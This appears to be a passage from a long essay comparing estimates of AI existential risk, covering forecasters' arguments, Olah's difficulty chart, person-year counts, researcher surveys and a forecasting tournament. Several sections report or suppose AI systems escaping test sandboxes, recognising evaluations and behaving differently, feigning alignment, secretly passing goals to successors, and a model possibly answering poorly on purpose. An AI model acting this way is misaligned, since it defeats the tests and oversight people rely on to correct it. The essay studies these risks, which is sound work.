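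Harms's objection to the arithmetic is stronger. He thinks Bentham's Bulldog made all three mistakes in what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", which can occur when people divide an event into stages and multiply the probabilities. They don't update enough after imagining that the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other routes to the same event, and they choose moderate probabilities for every stage, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely.

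The two alignment factors show the problem with updating. Together they give a 91 percent chance of solving alignment. But the later factor applies only to worlds where ordinary training has failed, and Harms notes that some of the reasons for optimism in those worlds rely on methods that have already failed, such as shaping a model's drives with rewards.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that alignment is easy, and that ordinary training and better methods each have a 95 percent chance of working if it is easy and a 20 percent chance if it is hard. Before anyone tries them, each has a 70 percent chance of working, as in the table. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that better methods work falls to 28 percent. With the other three factors unchanged, the total risk is 6.2 percent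 instead of 2.6 percent.

Bentham's Bulldog anticipated the charge. He said he was explicitly assuming the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply probabilities when an argument needs several things to be true. Both points are fair, but calling a probability conditional does not show that it has been adjusted enough for those failures.

Harms also lists routes to disaster that the five factors leave out. One hostile system might be enough to cause disaster even if the great majority are aligned, for example if it could hold humanity hostage with a biological weapon. People could also lose power gradually by handing more and more decisions to AI to keep up with competitors. Splitting an estimate into stages can exaggerate risk as easily as hide it. Someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving each year of the next century, because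 99 percent sounds modest, ends up with a 63 percent risk of extinction over the century.

The near-miss factor is the easiest to compare with events. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to cause or attempt something worse than Chernobyl before it can take over the world, and thinks this would probably lead to a ban. The Hugging Face attack did much less damage, so it hardly tests his prediction. Events in 2026 changed some minds. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone at an AI safety organisation who had put the risk at 5 to 15 percent without really feeling it, and who used to laugh at the idea of an AI escaping during a laboratory evaluation. But the 60 percent estimate is for a worldwide shutdown, which would require much more than concern among specialists.

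### Karnofsky's case for luck

In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky argues for the weaker claim that humanity has more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field devoted to preventing it stops growing, gains no influence and makes no surprising discoveries. That claim is consistent with putting the risk at 85 percent.

His scenario begins with developers trying to build a safe system of roughly human ability. In 2023 the most capable models learned mainly by predicting text, with a small amount of reinforcement learning afterwards. He thought danger was likely by default but not certain. Predicting text gives a model many human concepts, and with so little reinforcement learning it has few opportunities to gain by deceiving its supervisors. A few additions might make such a model powerful enough to transform the world while leaving both of these conditions in place.

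Developers could also take fairly simple precautions. They could train "watchdog" systems to argue that other systems are dangerous, while human auditors examine a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could attack their own models to find bad behaviour and train it away, even if their only motive is to avoid lawsuits. They might even find a way to use a model's internal states in training, though this could teach the model to disguise them. Karnofsky admits any of these could fail.

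Less careful developers could still build something dangerous, but by then people would have many safe systems to help them. These systems might find a cheap alignment method that everyone adopts, or help enforce safety standards. If safe systems greatly outnumbered dangerous ones, they could use that advantage to keep the dangerous ones outnumbered.

Karnofsky considers the usual objections to this picture plausible but gives each less than a 50 percent chance of being right. That is not quite enough to establish his conclusion. If there were five independent objections, each with a 40 percent chance of being right, and any one of them would make the plan fail if it were right, the chance that all five were wrong would be only about 8 percent.

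Since Karnofsky wrote the scenario, training has also changed in a way he expected to make alignment harder. He guessed that developers would come to rely more on rewarding outcomes, and Harms now lists reinforcement learning on checkable results among the main uses of computing power in training.

Karnofsky's scenario rests on his view that most successful projects, including the organisations he helped to build, look terrible up close. He expects AI safety measures to be full of holes, but thinks they could still work, as a mosquito net with holes can still prevent malaria.

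He also claims that "luck could be enough" should be the strong default, leaving pessimists to prove otherwise. He reasons that AI takeover is a fairly specific event, while a world with little further progress on safety could develop in many different ways.

Some readers thought this starting point needed its own argument. One accepted it only as a weak default. This reader argued that the inventors of social media and the modern food industry showed little foresight about the harm that followed, and saw no sign that people have ever really controlled technological progress. On this view, a good outcome would be surprising, because it would require people to become much better at solving problems together.

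The objection is sound, because takeover looks specific only under one description. "Humans keep control of systems far more capable than they are" is also a specific event, and that description makes survival the outcome that seems to need explaining. The same objection applies to the claim that new technologies fail by default, which Langosco used to support pessimism. Neither starting point is strong evidence until someone shows why AI belongs with the cases that support it. The reader similarly concluded that nobody yet knew enough about the difficulty of alignment or the speed of AI progress to be highly confident.

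That uncertainty is enough to support Karnofsky's practical point, because extra work is worth much more when the outcome could still go either way, as shown earlier by averaging over the unknown difficulty.

### Do doubts about high estimates also apply to low ones?

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks estimates of 70 or 80 percent for an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes are probably wrong. Much of his case is about how people come to hold such estimates.

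He first argues that the known arguments are skewed toward pessimism, because people who fear AI have spent years looking for reasons to worry and no community has spent the same effort looking for reasons to relax. As an invented example, suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and each pessimistic one doubles the odds of catastrophe while each optimistic one halves them. Someone who starts at 50 percent and weighs all twenty will stay at 50 percent. But if researchers have found eight of the pessimistic arguments and only four of the optimistic ones, the same person will end up at 94 percent, even after weighing every known argument correctly.

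A defender of high estimates replied that the field is now old enough for this to matter less. People on both sides have found most of the important arguments, and anyone can examine them directly. In the example, finding all ten pessimistic arguments and nine optimistic ones would give a risk of 67 percent.

Selection could just as easily affect low estimates. Someone who concludes that the risk is negligible has little reason to keep studying it, so the case for 1 percent may have had less testing, and poorly tested arguments justify less confidence whether they support a high or a low estimate. The same defender thought that people had put a lot of effort into arguing against AI risk, but that most of it was shallow, the kind that wins a casual argument.

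Sempere also suspects that social pressure raises some estimates of the risk. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often come to see the risk as higher. He distrusts this change because moving there is not evidence about AI. They may have heard good arguments, or they may have met people who expect agreement. In most other places, social pressure lowers estimates, because the idea of machines overthrowing humanity sounds like science fiction.

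Moderate estimates are also open to doubt. One of Sempere's readers said they found the pessimists' arguments persuasive but lowered their estimate to around 5 percent, partly because of worries like Sempere's. Another suspected that many people say 5 percent when they mean only that they cannot rule out catastrophe, and asked why they don't say 0.1 percent.

How much forecasters discount their own reasoning can affect their estimates more than any new evidence. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forecaster puts the risk at 42 percent by their own reasoning, then lowers it to 17 percent after considering other factors. The forecaster's earlier method had cut the estimate by a factor of more than ten, and most of the increase since then came from abandoning that method.

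Finally, Sempere objects that the case for high risk depends on long chains of imprecise concepts. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives an example. Companies may want "goal-directed" AI because it can carry out plans, and some goal-directed systems would try to control everything. But these may be two different kinds of goal-directedness. If there is a 60 percent chance that "goal-directed" means the same thing in both steps, that argument supports at most a 60 percent chance of its conclusion, however strong each step is separately.

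The case for low risk also relies on unclear terms. Belrose and Pope call neural networks "white boxes", which is true only in the sense that developers can read and change the numbers, not that they understand them. Byrnes got so tired of arguing about the term that he wanted everyone to stop using it. Bentham's Bulldog and Harms likewise disagree about whether to call the same polite models aligned. An unclear step in an argument for a safeguard should raise the estimated risk, just as one in an argument for catastrophe should lower it.

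Sempere's objections therefore weaken confident estimates, whether high or low. They weaken a high estimate more if it depends on a single long chain, and a low one more if it depends on a few untested safeguards. In log-odds, Bentham's Bulldog's risk estimate of 2.6 percent is as far from 50 percent as an estimate of 97.4 percent would be.

Carlsmith tests estimates near 1 percent by noting that a consistent person should expect new evidence, on average, to leave their estimate unchanged. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent must therefore think there is at most a 10 percent chance that they will ever put it at 10 percent. If they expect a year of reading about AI to raise their estimate that much, they should either raise it now or explain why the reading would mislead them. Similarly, someone at 99 percent should see at most a 10 percent chance of ever coming down to 90 percent.

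### Scott Alexander's middle estimate

Scott Alexander put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 33 percent in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. He gave reasons for being neither confident nor hopeless, but the exact figure does not follow from them.

Alexander frames the question as a race between AI that can secretly invent a weapon that kills everyone and AI that is cooperative and intelligent enough to help people prevent this. He expects the helpful AI to come first, because the dangerous AI must work in hiding while the helpful AI gets computing power, data and human assistance. Millions of helpful AIs, each as capable as a great scientist, might solve alignment or at least prepare defences.

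The plan fails if the AI helpers only pretend to share their developers' goals. Suppose developers train a system to bake cakes, but it comes to prefer some odd crystal of sugar and fat. If it understands its situation, it will keep baking cakes until nobody can stop it from making the crystal instead. If developers asked a system like this to solve alignment, it could give them a convincing answer that doesn't work.

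Alexander identifies six questions that separate optimists from pessimists:

- Do AI systems come to pursue a single goal gradually or suddenly?
- Would they cooperate with each other against people?
- Can people check an alignment solution that they could not have found themselves?
- How hard is it to invent a weapon that kills everyone?
- Does AI progress continue steadily or jump?
- How would people react if they caught a few systems pretending?

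He leans towards the hopeful answer on gradual change, cooperation, checking and steady progress. He leaves the question about weapons open and is not very hopeful about people's reactions. A risk of 33 percent is a reasonable estimate given these views, but someone who shares them could defend 15 or 50 percent.

By June 2026, in *My AI Opinions*, Alexander's estimate had fallen to 20 percent, now defined as the chance that AI systems will want to eliminate humanity when people can no longer stop them. He finds language models surprisingly friendly, and sees some evidence that training a model to be good in one respect can improve it in others. If humanity avoids this fate, he gives a 30 percent chance that something else will permanently limit its future, such as a partly misaligned AI, a tyrannical government or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Including these other permanent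 disasters more than doubles his estimate, to 44 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3).

He keeps his estimate at 20 percent even though he sees a 40 percent chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause. His main reason is that a pause might only delay the danger, but he also admits that he may be attached to a figure that sounds neither too high nor too low.

*My AI Opinions* is also unusually explicit about how much safety work lowers the risk. Alexander would put the risk at 50 percent if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. He thinks their current efforts lower it to 20 percent, which raises the odds of a good outcome from 1:1 to 4:1, a gain of two bits. He also thinks a very good alignment team with plenty of time and computing power would leave the risk 20 percentage points lower than a mediocre, rushed team would.

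If the better team lowers the risk from 30 to 10 percent, it multiplies the odds of success by about 3.9. The same factor lowers a starting risk of 99 percent to only 96.25 percent, and a starting risk of 1 percent to about 0.26 percent.

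## Judging alignment's difficulty by the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP

How much safety work achieves depends on how hard alignment is. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of neural networks, drew a chart of this difficulty. Its horizontal axis runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to "impossible". Apollo is the programme that put people on the Moon, and P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The chart's curves show how likely people with different views think each level of difficulty is.

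The idea comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing methods such as training on human ratings are nearly enough. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In pessimistic ones, people cannot control a system much more capable than they are, so they must not build it. Anthropic considers a wide range of scenarios plausible. Its curve on Olah's chart peaks between the steam engine and Apollo, with a smaller peak near "impossible".

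In a threshold model, alignment succeeds if people finish a required amount of work before anyone builds superintelligence. The axis shows how much work might be required, and each curve shows one person's uncertainty about that amount. The chance of success is the probability that the work finished in time is enough. Suppose someone assigns 10 percent to alignment being trivial, 30 percent to it being as hard as the steam engine, 35 percent to Apollo, 15 percent to P versus NP and 10 percent to it being impossible. Enough work to solve a problem as hard as the steam engine gives a 40 percent chance of success, and enough for one as hard as Apollo gives 75 percent. The chance can't exceed 90 percent because this person assigns 10 percent to impossible, whereas a logistic curve keeps rising towards 100 percent as more work is done.

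### Counting person-years

Olah's axis has no units. In a 2026 essay, an alignment researcher tried to add them by asking AI models, mainly Claude, to roughly estimate the person-years of work on each problem.

| Problem | Period | Person-years | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Safety work only, including boiler inspection |
| Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | All the rocketry that led to the Moon landings |
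| P versus NP | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 so far | Unsolved |
| AI safety and alignment | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 so far | Unsolved |

The range for alignment is wide partly because Claude and ChatGPT gave different estimates. Claude's went no higher than about 12,600, while ChatGPT's reached 26,000. The researcher found no clear reason for the gap and considered whether one of the models was deliberately giving a poor answer.

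He then compared how far the two finished projects had come after the same amount of work. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years in about 1870, when engineers had safety valves and the first two laws of thermodynamics but still had 75 to 88 percent of the work ahead. By 27,000 person-years, they had nearly or completely finished. Rocketry went from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years between 1945 and 1954. By 1954, an American test missile had flown 200 miles, and most informed people would have expected a Moon landing to take decades or generations.

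Alignment seems less advanced to him than steam-engine safety was at that stage but more advanced than rocketry was, so he expects it to need more work than steam-engine safety and less than rocketry. His gut feeling is that researchers have done about 10 percent of the work, or perhaps 20 percent if he leaves out routine tasks that AI could do under supervision. Together with his person-year range, those percentages imply a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. The low end would make alignment about as hard as steam-engine safety, and the high end is a twelfth of the work Apollo took.

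The field has been growing by about 20 percent a year. At that rate, the total work done will be 2.5 times as large in five years. The researcher would like growth of 50 percent a year, which would make it about four times as large. The same arithmetic shows how long the whole job would take:

| Share done now | Share done in five years, 20% growth | Share done in five years, 50% growth | Years to finish, 20% growth | Years to finish, 50% growth |
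|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 40% | 13 | 8 |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 9 | 6 |

He assumes that people have perhaps 5 to 20 years to solve alignment, and wants to finish within five. He thinks it will "very likely not" be ready in time, so he also wants to gain time, if possible through an international pause. He does not want AI that is only roughly aligned to do the rest of the work alone, because people might miss its mistakes or sabotage. But he hopes that a half-finished science of alignment could at least prove the danger well enough to persuade governments to pause.

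How long alignment would take depends heavily on where it falls on Olah's axis. If the field started from 10,000 person-years and grew by 20 percent a year, it would match the total for steam-engine safety in about four years and the total for Apollo in about 32.

### What the count leaves out

The estimate that researchers have done 10 percent of the work is a judgment about how much they now understand, not a calculation from the person-years. Someone who judged this differently could use the same person-year counts to reach a very different total.

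The effort already spent on an unsolved problem reveals little about its difficulty. The chart places P versus NP beyond Apollo, yet mathematicians have spent fewer person-years on it than engineers spent on steam-engine safety. Those person-years are only a lower bound on what a solution will take. The researcher guesses that the total will be 6,000 to 60,000, but calls the guess very arbitrary. If the total were ten million, the first 6,000 might look exactly the same.

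He concludes that beyond Apollo the axis measures the need for a new idea rather than the amount of work, and governments can't get a new idea just by hiring more people. He thinks someone who puts alignment there should believe that much current research will be useless for superintelligence, and that success depends on an abstract advance that few people or none are working on. He finds this a little implausible. He expects AI safety to be more like aviation safety, where engineers add one precaution after another, than like cryptography, where a single discovery can be decisive. MIRI, which sees no promising approach, would disagree. On its view, the share of the work done could be close to zero however many person-years people have spent.

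The choice of comparisons also favours optimism. The total effort behind steam-engine safety and Apollo is known because people finished them. Problems that people abandoned after comparable effort can appear on the scale only as lower bounds.

The two totals also cover different kinds of work. Boiler inspectors account for about two thirds of the steam-engine figure, leaving 5,000 to 10,000 person-years for research and engineering. Alignment research has probably used that much already without being close to a solution, which suggests that alignment is the harder research problem. The Apollo figure, by contrast, includes all the engineering needed to reach the Moon, not only the work of making the trip safe.

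The difficulty of alignment also depends on how reliable a solution has to be. Six of the seven Apollo missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. An alignment method with the same record would carry a 14 percent risk of failure. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. The final improvements in reliability could take more work than everything before them.

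Person-years become an even worse measure when AI does much of the research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Fable 5.2 turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. This took 30 hours and, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 1,000 AI agents. That is 30,000 agent-hours, or 15 working years of 2,000 hours each, but nobody can say how many years of human work it replaced. Translating a known proof also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check the result.

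AI helps alignment researchers gain ground only if it speeds up their work more than it speeds up the rest of AI development. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. If alignment research also speeds up by 1.9, five years of it will take about 2.6 years. But if superintelligence then arrives in 2.6 years instead of five, researchers will have finished the same share of the work as they would have without the speedup.

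### Could an easy problem still be fatal?

Engineers developing the steam engine could learn from explosions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger rates alignment as about as hard as the steam engine, or easier, if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, expects people to succeed in that case.

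*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies that people would probably die anyway. Its example is Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769 after four years of work. Earlier steam engines were pumps, which did not need brakes, and Cugnot built his vehicle without any. He allegedly drove it into a wall. Later builders could add brakes, but nobody could correct a similar oversight in a superintelligence after it had killed everyone.

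The post describes two ways this could happen. Developers might align one model, then find that the same methods fail on a much more capable successor. A little experimenting would fix the problem, but the new model deceives its testers or escapes before they can try. Or a developer might know how to align superintelligence but skip the work because a competitor is close behind.

The most favourable case the post considers is that alignment is easy and methods developed on weaker systems also work on superintelligence. The post calls this case unlikely, and even here its off-the-cuff estimate of the chance of extinction from misalignment is 10 percent.

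The post's title is true only if the overall risk is much higher. If alignment is easy and the methods have a 30 percent chance of carrying over, the risk when they don't carry over must be above 67 percent for the total risk to exceed 50 percent. The post offers stories about that case but doesn't estimate its risk. One commenter similarly objected that most alignment researchers already consider the risk of relying on AI to solve alignment unacceptable, but a risk can be unacceptable without being above 50 percent.

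Another commenter argued that developers will probably train many smaller versions of the same kind of system before they build superintelligence. A disastrous new problem could appear at any step from one generation to the next, the commenter said, but that does not make one likely at every step, particularly if the last few went well.

Several readers thought the post had misunderstood Olah's chart. Some took "steam engine" to mean a world where developers can correct their early mistakes, so a problem with only one attempt would belong further along the axis. Another thought the axis showed only total person-hours, not how people spend them. In that case, the post is right that the chart leaves out something important, and a forecaster has to estimate separately whether developers will get to correct their mistakes. But if the axis already includes the danger of having only one attempt,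 a separate estimate would count it twice. Neither reading covers the possibility that developers have a solution and don't use it.

### Good behaviour as evidence

People who agree that today's models behave well can still disagree widely about the risk. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. At the midpoints of the two ranges, his odds of avoiding extinction rose about twelvefold, or 3.6 bits.

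Hubinger also thinks that current models are well aligned. If he had to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and those of a typical human, he would probably choose Claude's. Yet his estimates have hardly moved. Early in 2024 he gave probabilities that each of three problems would be catastrophic:

| How a model could become misaligned | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
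|---|---|---|
| Training it to predict text is enough on its own | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | No new figure |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world creates an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | No new figure |

If the three problems are independent and the missing figures have not changed, the middle values give a combined risk of 37 percent in 2024 and 34 percent in 2025. That is an improvement of only about 0.2 bits, and the good news concerns the problem Hubinger already considered least likely.

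Misaligned personas have been the main problem of this kind in practice, but Hubinger thinks developers have met only the easy version. The personas found so far are easy to spot because they state their bad intentions in their reasoning. Developers have done little training on long tasks, such as running a company for years, where a system could do better by acquiring money and influence, so he thinks the danger from such tasks has hardly had a chance to appear. People can also still check a model's work by reading it, but they will lose that ability when models do things people cannot understand.

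A twelvefold update like Dalrymple's would make sense for someone who thinks the good behaviour of today's models was 96 percent likely if alignment is easy and 8 percent likely if it is hard. Someone who puts those figures at 96 and 84 percent should update by a factor of only 1.14, about as much as Hubinger. In 2023, Anthropic gave a reason for the smaller update when it warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

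Optimists reply that models' polite behavior is not their only evidence. The researcher who counted person-years says his estimate of the risk has at least halved, partly because language models learn so much about human values from text. He also points to how quickly researchers can now fix some faults. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model on one narrow bad task could make it malicious in general. By June, several teams had explained the effect and found ways to reverse it.

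Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, stresses that developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doesn't expect any single new model to be able to take over the world, so developers should be able to learn from each failure. Hubinger answered that a misaligned model would not need to take over itself, because it could help design its successor, secretly pass on its goals, and leave the takeover to a later model.

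Like Belrose and Pope, Garriga-Alonso hopes that each aligned model can supervise a slightly smarter successor. Hubinger suspects that the gap between generations will grow, because capabilities improve exponentially. A critic pointed out that whether the gap grows depends on the unit used to measure it. METR's time horizons grow exponentially in hours, but their logarithm grows linearly, and nobody has shown which measure matches the difficulty of supervision.

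### Fewer escapes and more suspicion

Anthropic's Mythos models quickly became less likely to escape a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a system, in the company's tests. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and gave the models more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The odds of an escape fell about twentyfold from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2.

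An optimist can fairly count this as a success for ordinary methods, achieved within months while the models became more capable. But developers can easily detect an escape from a sandbox, and Hubinger already expected them to fix faults of that kind. The result is little evidence of whether they can fix faults that a model hides.

In June, Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low". In November it rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations from Mythos 5.2 as "low", one step worse, even though the new model escaped far less often. Such a rating must also account for how much harm a model could do and how far its testers can trust their tests.

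That trust is harder to justify when models recognise the tests. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share one underlying model, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) also cites company audits that examined the model's internal states. In 43 percent of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this appeared to shape one of its choices, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

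Suppose that Mythos 5.2 recognised 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios as tests and never escaped in those. Its escape rate in the other 57 percent would then be roughly 5.4 percent, still far below 39 percent. If its rate in unrecognised scenarios were still 39 percent, the model would have had to recognise about 92 percent of the scenarios, and never escape in those, to produce the same overall result.

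The audit does not rule this out. It used different scenarios, and its 43 percent figure excludes cases where the model noticed a test but investigators saw no effect on its choices. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes, and that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Optimists and pessimists could disagree even about what a failed test shows. Suppose a leading developer shelves a model because it fails the company's alignment tests. An optimist would point out that the tests found the problem and that the company acted on it despite strong competition. A pessimist would reply that the developer, after years of alignment work, had still trained a model it did not trust, and that a model better at deception might have passed.

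Both could learn more by finding out how often such tests miss a fault. Hubinger recommends deliberately building misaligned models, known as model organisms, to practise on. Suppose a new model has a 20 percent chance of hiding a serious fault, and a sound model always passes the tests. If testers catch nine out of ten planted faults, and natural faults are no harder to find, a pass lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If they catch only half, a pass lowers it to 11 percent. The assumption that natural faults are no harder to find is weak, because researchers can plant only the kinds of misalignment they have already thought of.

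## What surveys show about why estimates differ

Most estimates discussed so far come from people who chose to write about AI risk. Surveys also reach researchers who have never published an opinion on it, and make it easier to separate real disagreement from differences in the question asked.

### What AI researchers answered

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

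| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question's median answer was twice as high as the first question's. It should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Each person saw only one version, and random assignment should have made the groups similar, so the wording probably caused the difference. Naming a cause may have made the event easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates gave much lower estimates if they first saw the odds of other rare events.

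The means are much higher than the medians because some people gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 90 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.4 percent. Without the last answer, the median is still 5 percent but the mean falls to 8.2 percent. No low answer can balance the 90, because an answer can be at most five points below the median. The median describes a typical researcher, but the mean is more useful to an outsider who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, for the same reason that the arithmetic mean suited Bates's possible worlds.

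Earlier waves asked about "extremely bad" long-run effects such as extinction. The median was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), though another team got 2 percent with a similar question. A newer wave took place in 2024 and is covered in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI said the project's surveys gave a median chance of about 10 percent that AI "kills us all" (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). In 2023, only the question about losing control had a median of about 10 percent, and it covered disempowerment as well as death.

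Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and those worried about AI might have been more willing to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that such self-selection did not produce the 5 percent median, because the invitation did not mention risk and people who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median. Self-selection may matter a great deal in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a nearly identical question before the event began.

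Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. The three extinction questions did not include this assumption, yet their medians were similar, so it probably had little effect on the 5 percent. Dietterich also complained more broadly that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat. This is harder to dismiss, because a small change of wording can double the median.

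### Ten percent of what?

People often quote a 10 percent risk from AI, but they use the number for very different events. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts gave a 10 percent chance to a much smaller disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a third example, from a regular panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters.

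| Who gave about 10 percent | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI causes human extinction | Ten years | None |
| Median AI researcher in 2023 | Loss of control causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | None |
| Median expert on the panel | AI causes a catastrophe in which over 10 percent of people die within five years | 2100 | AI progress by 2030 is rapid |
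| More than 270 experts | AI causes over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | No additional safeguards |

Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must also put the chance of a million deaths within ten years above 10 percent, but someone who accepts only the last row could still think extinction almost impossible.

The panel's answers from May and June 2026 show how much estimates for the same event depend on the deadline and the condition. "Slow" progress here means AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and "rapid" means it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

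| Deadline | Expert median if progress is slow | Expert median if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same experts gave both the lowest and highest figures, which differ by about seven doublings of the odds. Their median estimate was 62 percent for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

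Some writers also don't say what their estimates are conditional on. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) distinguishes the chance of extinction this century from the chance of extinction once AI can do all economically valuable work better than people. The first figure includes the possibility that nobody builds such AI this century.

Two people who agree about the risk can give different estimates because they were asked different questions. Suppose two colleagues both see a 10 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2030, and a 50 percent chance that it promptly takes over if so. A journalist asks one of them for the risk that superintelligence takes over by 2030 and hears 5 percent. Another journalist asks the other how likely a takeover is if someone builds superintelligence by then, and hears 50 percent. A newspaper could mistakenly present them as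 an optimist and a pessimist.

Estimates still differ when experts are asked the same question. In November 2026 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

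### Forecasters who argued for months

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tested whether discussion could bring people's estimates closer together. The 169 participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, and "superforecasters", who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They exchanged arguments for four months and could earn money by persuading each other.

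The gap between the groups hardly changed. The median specialist gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. Both figures cover extinction from any cause, although *Expert Opinion* attributes them to AI. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3 and 0.4 percent, three doublings apart. Individual answers varied far more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, or 19 doublings.

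The institute then ran a smaller, 22-person collaboration between specialists who were worried about AI and sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group moved its estimate far towards the other's.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

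Asking about a longer period and a broader range of outcomes narrowed the gap much more. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Those estimates differ by less than one doubling, compared with nearly eight for a catastrophe by 2100. This suggests that the sceptics mostly doubted AI could do so much damage so soon, but were not confident that it would turn out well.

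The groups also started from different assumptions. Many sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that a claim about extinction needs unusually strong evidence. The worried specialists gave more weight to theoretical arguments about what very capable systems would do.

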